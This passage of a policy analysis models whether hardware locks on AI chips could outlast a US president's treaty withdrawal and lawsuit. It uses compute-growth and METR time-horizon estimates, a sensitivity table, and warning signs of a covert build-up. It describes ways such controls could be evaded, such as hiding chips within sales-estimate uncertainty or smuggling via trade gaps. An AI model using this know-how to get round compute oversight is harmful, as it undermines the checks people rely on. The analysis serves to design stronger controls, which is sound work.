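If every new chip comes without a lock, the veto fails on either measure before a 356-day lawsuit ends, even with perfect locks on the old chips. To keep *R* at 540 days or more, the allies could leave no more than about 12% of new capacity unlocked for running agents, or 32% for raw computing. A treaty that locks only the chips bought at the start is therefore much weaker than it looks, and a rule covering new chips matters at least as much as the quality of the locks.

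These are extrapolations from a single year. Newer chips, which run agents much more efficiently, drove much of the 4.6-fold growth, and Epoch expects the pace to slow. That figure also describes running AI rather than training it, so the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing is probably the better guide to a forbidden training run. An older estimate from Epoch AI put the growth of total computing capacity at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would leave the locked chips with 30% of the total after a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some evidence that growth in new capacity is slowing further, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

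The estimates are also global. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US. The table describes the US alone only if the US keeps receiving that share, which an allied supply ban would try to prevent. Li and Bye (2026) point out in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits chip production, and that slow data centre construction can delay the use of finished chips. Both would make *R* longer than the formula gives.

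### How much stronger AI gets during the wait

A long notice period gives courts more time, but the AI that a president could use at the end of it will be more capable. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures progress by "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows by

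$$2^{6/3.6} \approx 3.2 \quad \text{and} \quad 2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$$

times during notice periods of six and twelve months. The best public models had reached 27 hours. If the trend held, a president who gave notice then would have models with a horizon of about 86 hours after six months and 272 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, after a year.

This affects *R* as well as the temptation to leave. "Equal compute" is a sensible target on day zero, but if a better model can do the forbidden job on a quarter of the chips a year later, the president needs only that quarter. A drafter should base *R* on the smallest amount of compute that could do the job and re-estimate that amount every year.

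The growth rate seems less sensitive to measurement error than the time horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, reworks METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 3.6-month doubling time is equally stable, growth over twelve months would be between about 8-fold and 13-fold. The doubling time might also change if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which the analyst could not test.

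The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon does not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Current models are well past that range, so the finding is mainly a reason not to assume that progress on very long tasks will follow the same curve.

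The bigger doubt is whether the tests resemble the work a president would want done. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks are software, machine learning and cybersecurity work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that AI does worse on messier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend implies.

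Naam's comparison matters a great deal for a plot that depends on running ministries or persuading generals, but less for one that depends on hacking, which is close to what METR tests. Progress could also speed up during a notice period. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. The tenfold figure is better read as a reason to avoid fixed capability limits in a treaty than as a forecast of the capabilities a president will have on a given day.

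### Which input changes the result most

With no head start, the 540-day locks outlast the exit by 184 days. Changing one input at a time over illustrative ranges shows how fragile that result is.

| Input | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | 55 to 1,461 days | From 485 days to spare to 921 days short |
| *R* | 180 to 720 days | From 176 days short to 364 days to spare |
| *P* | 0 to 400 days | From 184 days to spare to 216 days short |
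| *L* | 3 to 90 days | 184 days to spare throughout |
| *N*, if the president ignores it | Any | 184 days to spare throughout |

One day counts the same in *R*, *P* or *C*, so *C* affects the result most because it has the widest range. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills 55 days after it began, but if only voters can reverse an exit, a president who leaves the treaty on the first day of a term has 1,461 days until the next inauguration. Relying on any lock for that long would be unwise, so the veto has to include a way for courts, Congress or the allies to act sooner.

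Of the variables engineers can change, *R* matters most. *L* does not affect the final result, but it determines how long a president can misuse permissions already on the chips, and a shorter *L* makes the outage longer.

An average value of *R* can also mislead. Suppose engineers think the locks will last anywhere from 180 to 900 days, with every value equally likely. The average is 540 days, yet the chance of outlasting a 356-day case is only 76%. With a 200-day head start, it falls to 48%. A drafter should therefore ask the engineers for their pessimistic estimate and work out what would happen to the veto if that estimate is right.

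### Signs that a president is preparing to leave

When *C* is 356 days, the 540-day locks are long enough to cover a head start of up to 184 days. If the allies check every chip store and data centre every 90 days, and the checks work, a president can't gain much more than 90 days before they find out. The allies and Congress can then begin to respond, although a court may still call a lawsuit premature until the president gives notice of withdrawal.

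Before past presidents withdrew from treaties, there were signs that the government was preparing to do without the agreement, as with the INF missile research, or had stopped investing in it, as with the Open Skies aircraft. For compute, the equivalent would be funding for a large data centre outside the agreement, or a halt in spending on the shared one. Sudden accusations against an ally may be a pretext for suspension, especially if no inspection has found anything. A request for a legal opinion on withdrawal would be a strong sign, but it could stay secret for years, as the NAFTA opinion did.

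The people who run the machines might notice other things first:

- The operator asks for longer permissions or tries to store them up.
- Monitoring equipment fails more often, or only in some buildings.
- Federal contractors hire engineers who know how the locks work.
- A chip designer orders memory for a version of its chip without a lock.
- American staff take over maintenance that an allied company used to do.

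South Korean memory makers could see the chip orders before any chips were finished, so requiring allied suppliers to report those orders would give the earliest warning of a physical build-up.

Outsiders can follow part of that build-up. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track the construction of large data centres, and its *AI chips* offers public databases of chip sales and imports. Trade records can reveal hidden shipments when two countries' figures disagree. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

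None of this would reliably expose a careful president. Satellite images can't show whether the chips in a building have locks, and trade records don't cover chips that never cross a border. Sales estimates are also too rough. Epoch AI's estimate for one family of Nvidia chips in the third quarter of 2024 ranges from about 676,000 to 930,000 units. Someone could hide 100,000 chips within that range, ten times the number that Petrie's off-switch is meant to keep out of unauthorised hands. The allies would need a register of individual chips and inspectors to check serial numbers against it.

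Most warnings would still be false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a president is preparing an exit in 5% of years, and that a particular sign appears in 80% of those years and 20% of ordinary ones. When the sign appears, the chance of a real plan is only

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.95} \approx 17\%$$

If a second, independent sign with the same record appears, the chance rises from 17% to 46%. At 17%, a trade war would be reckless, and it would be better to make new permissions last three days instead of 30 while inspectors investigate. This would cause an honest government some inconvenience but give a dishonest one far less time to misuse the chips.
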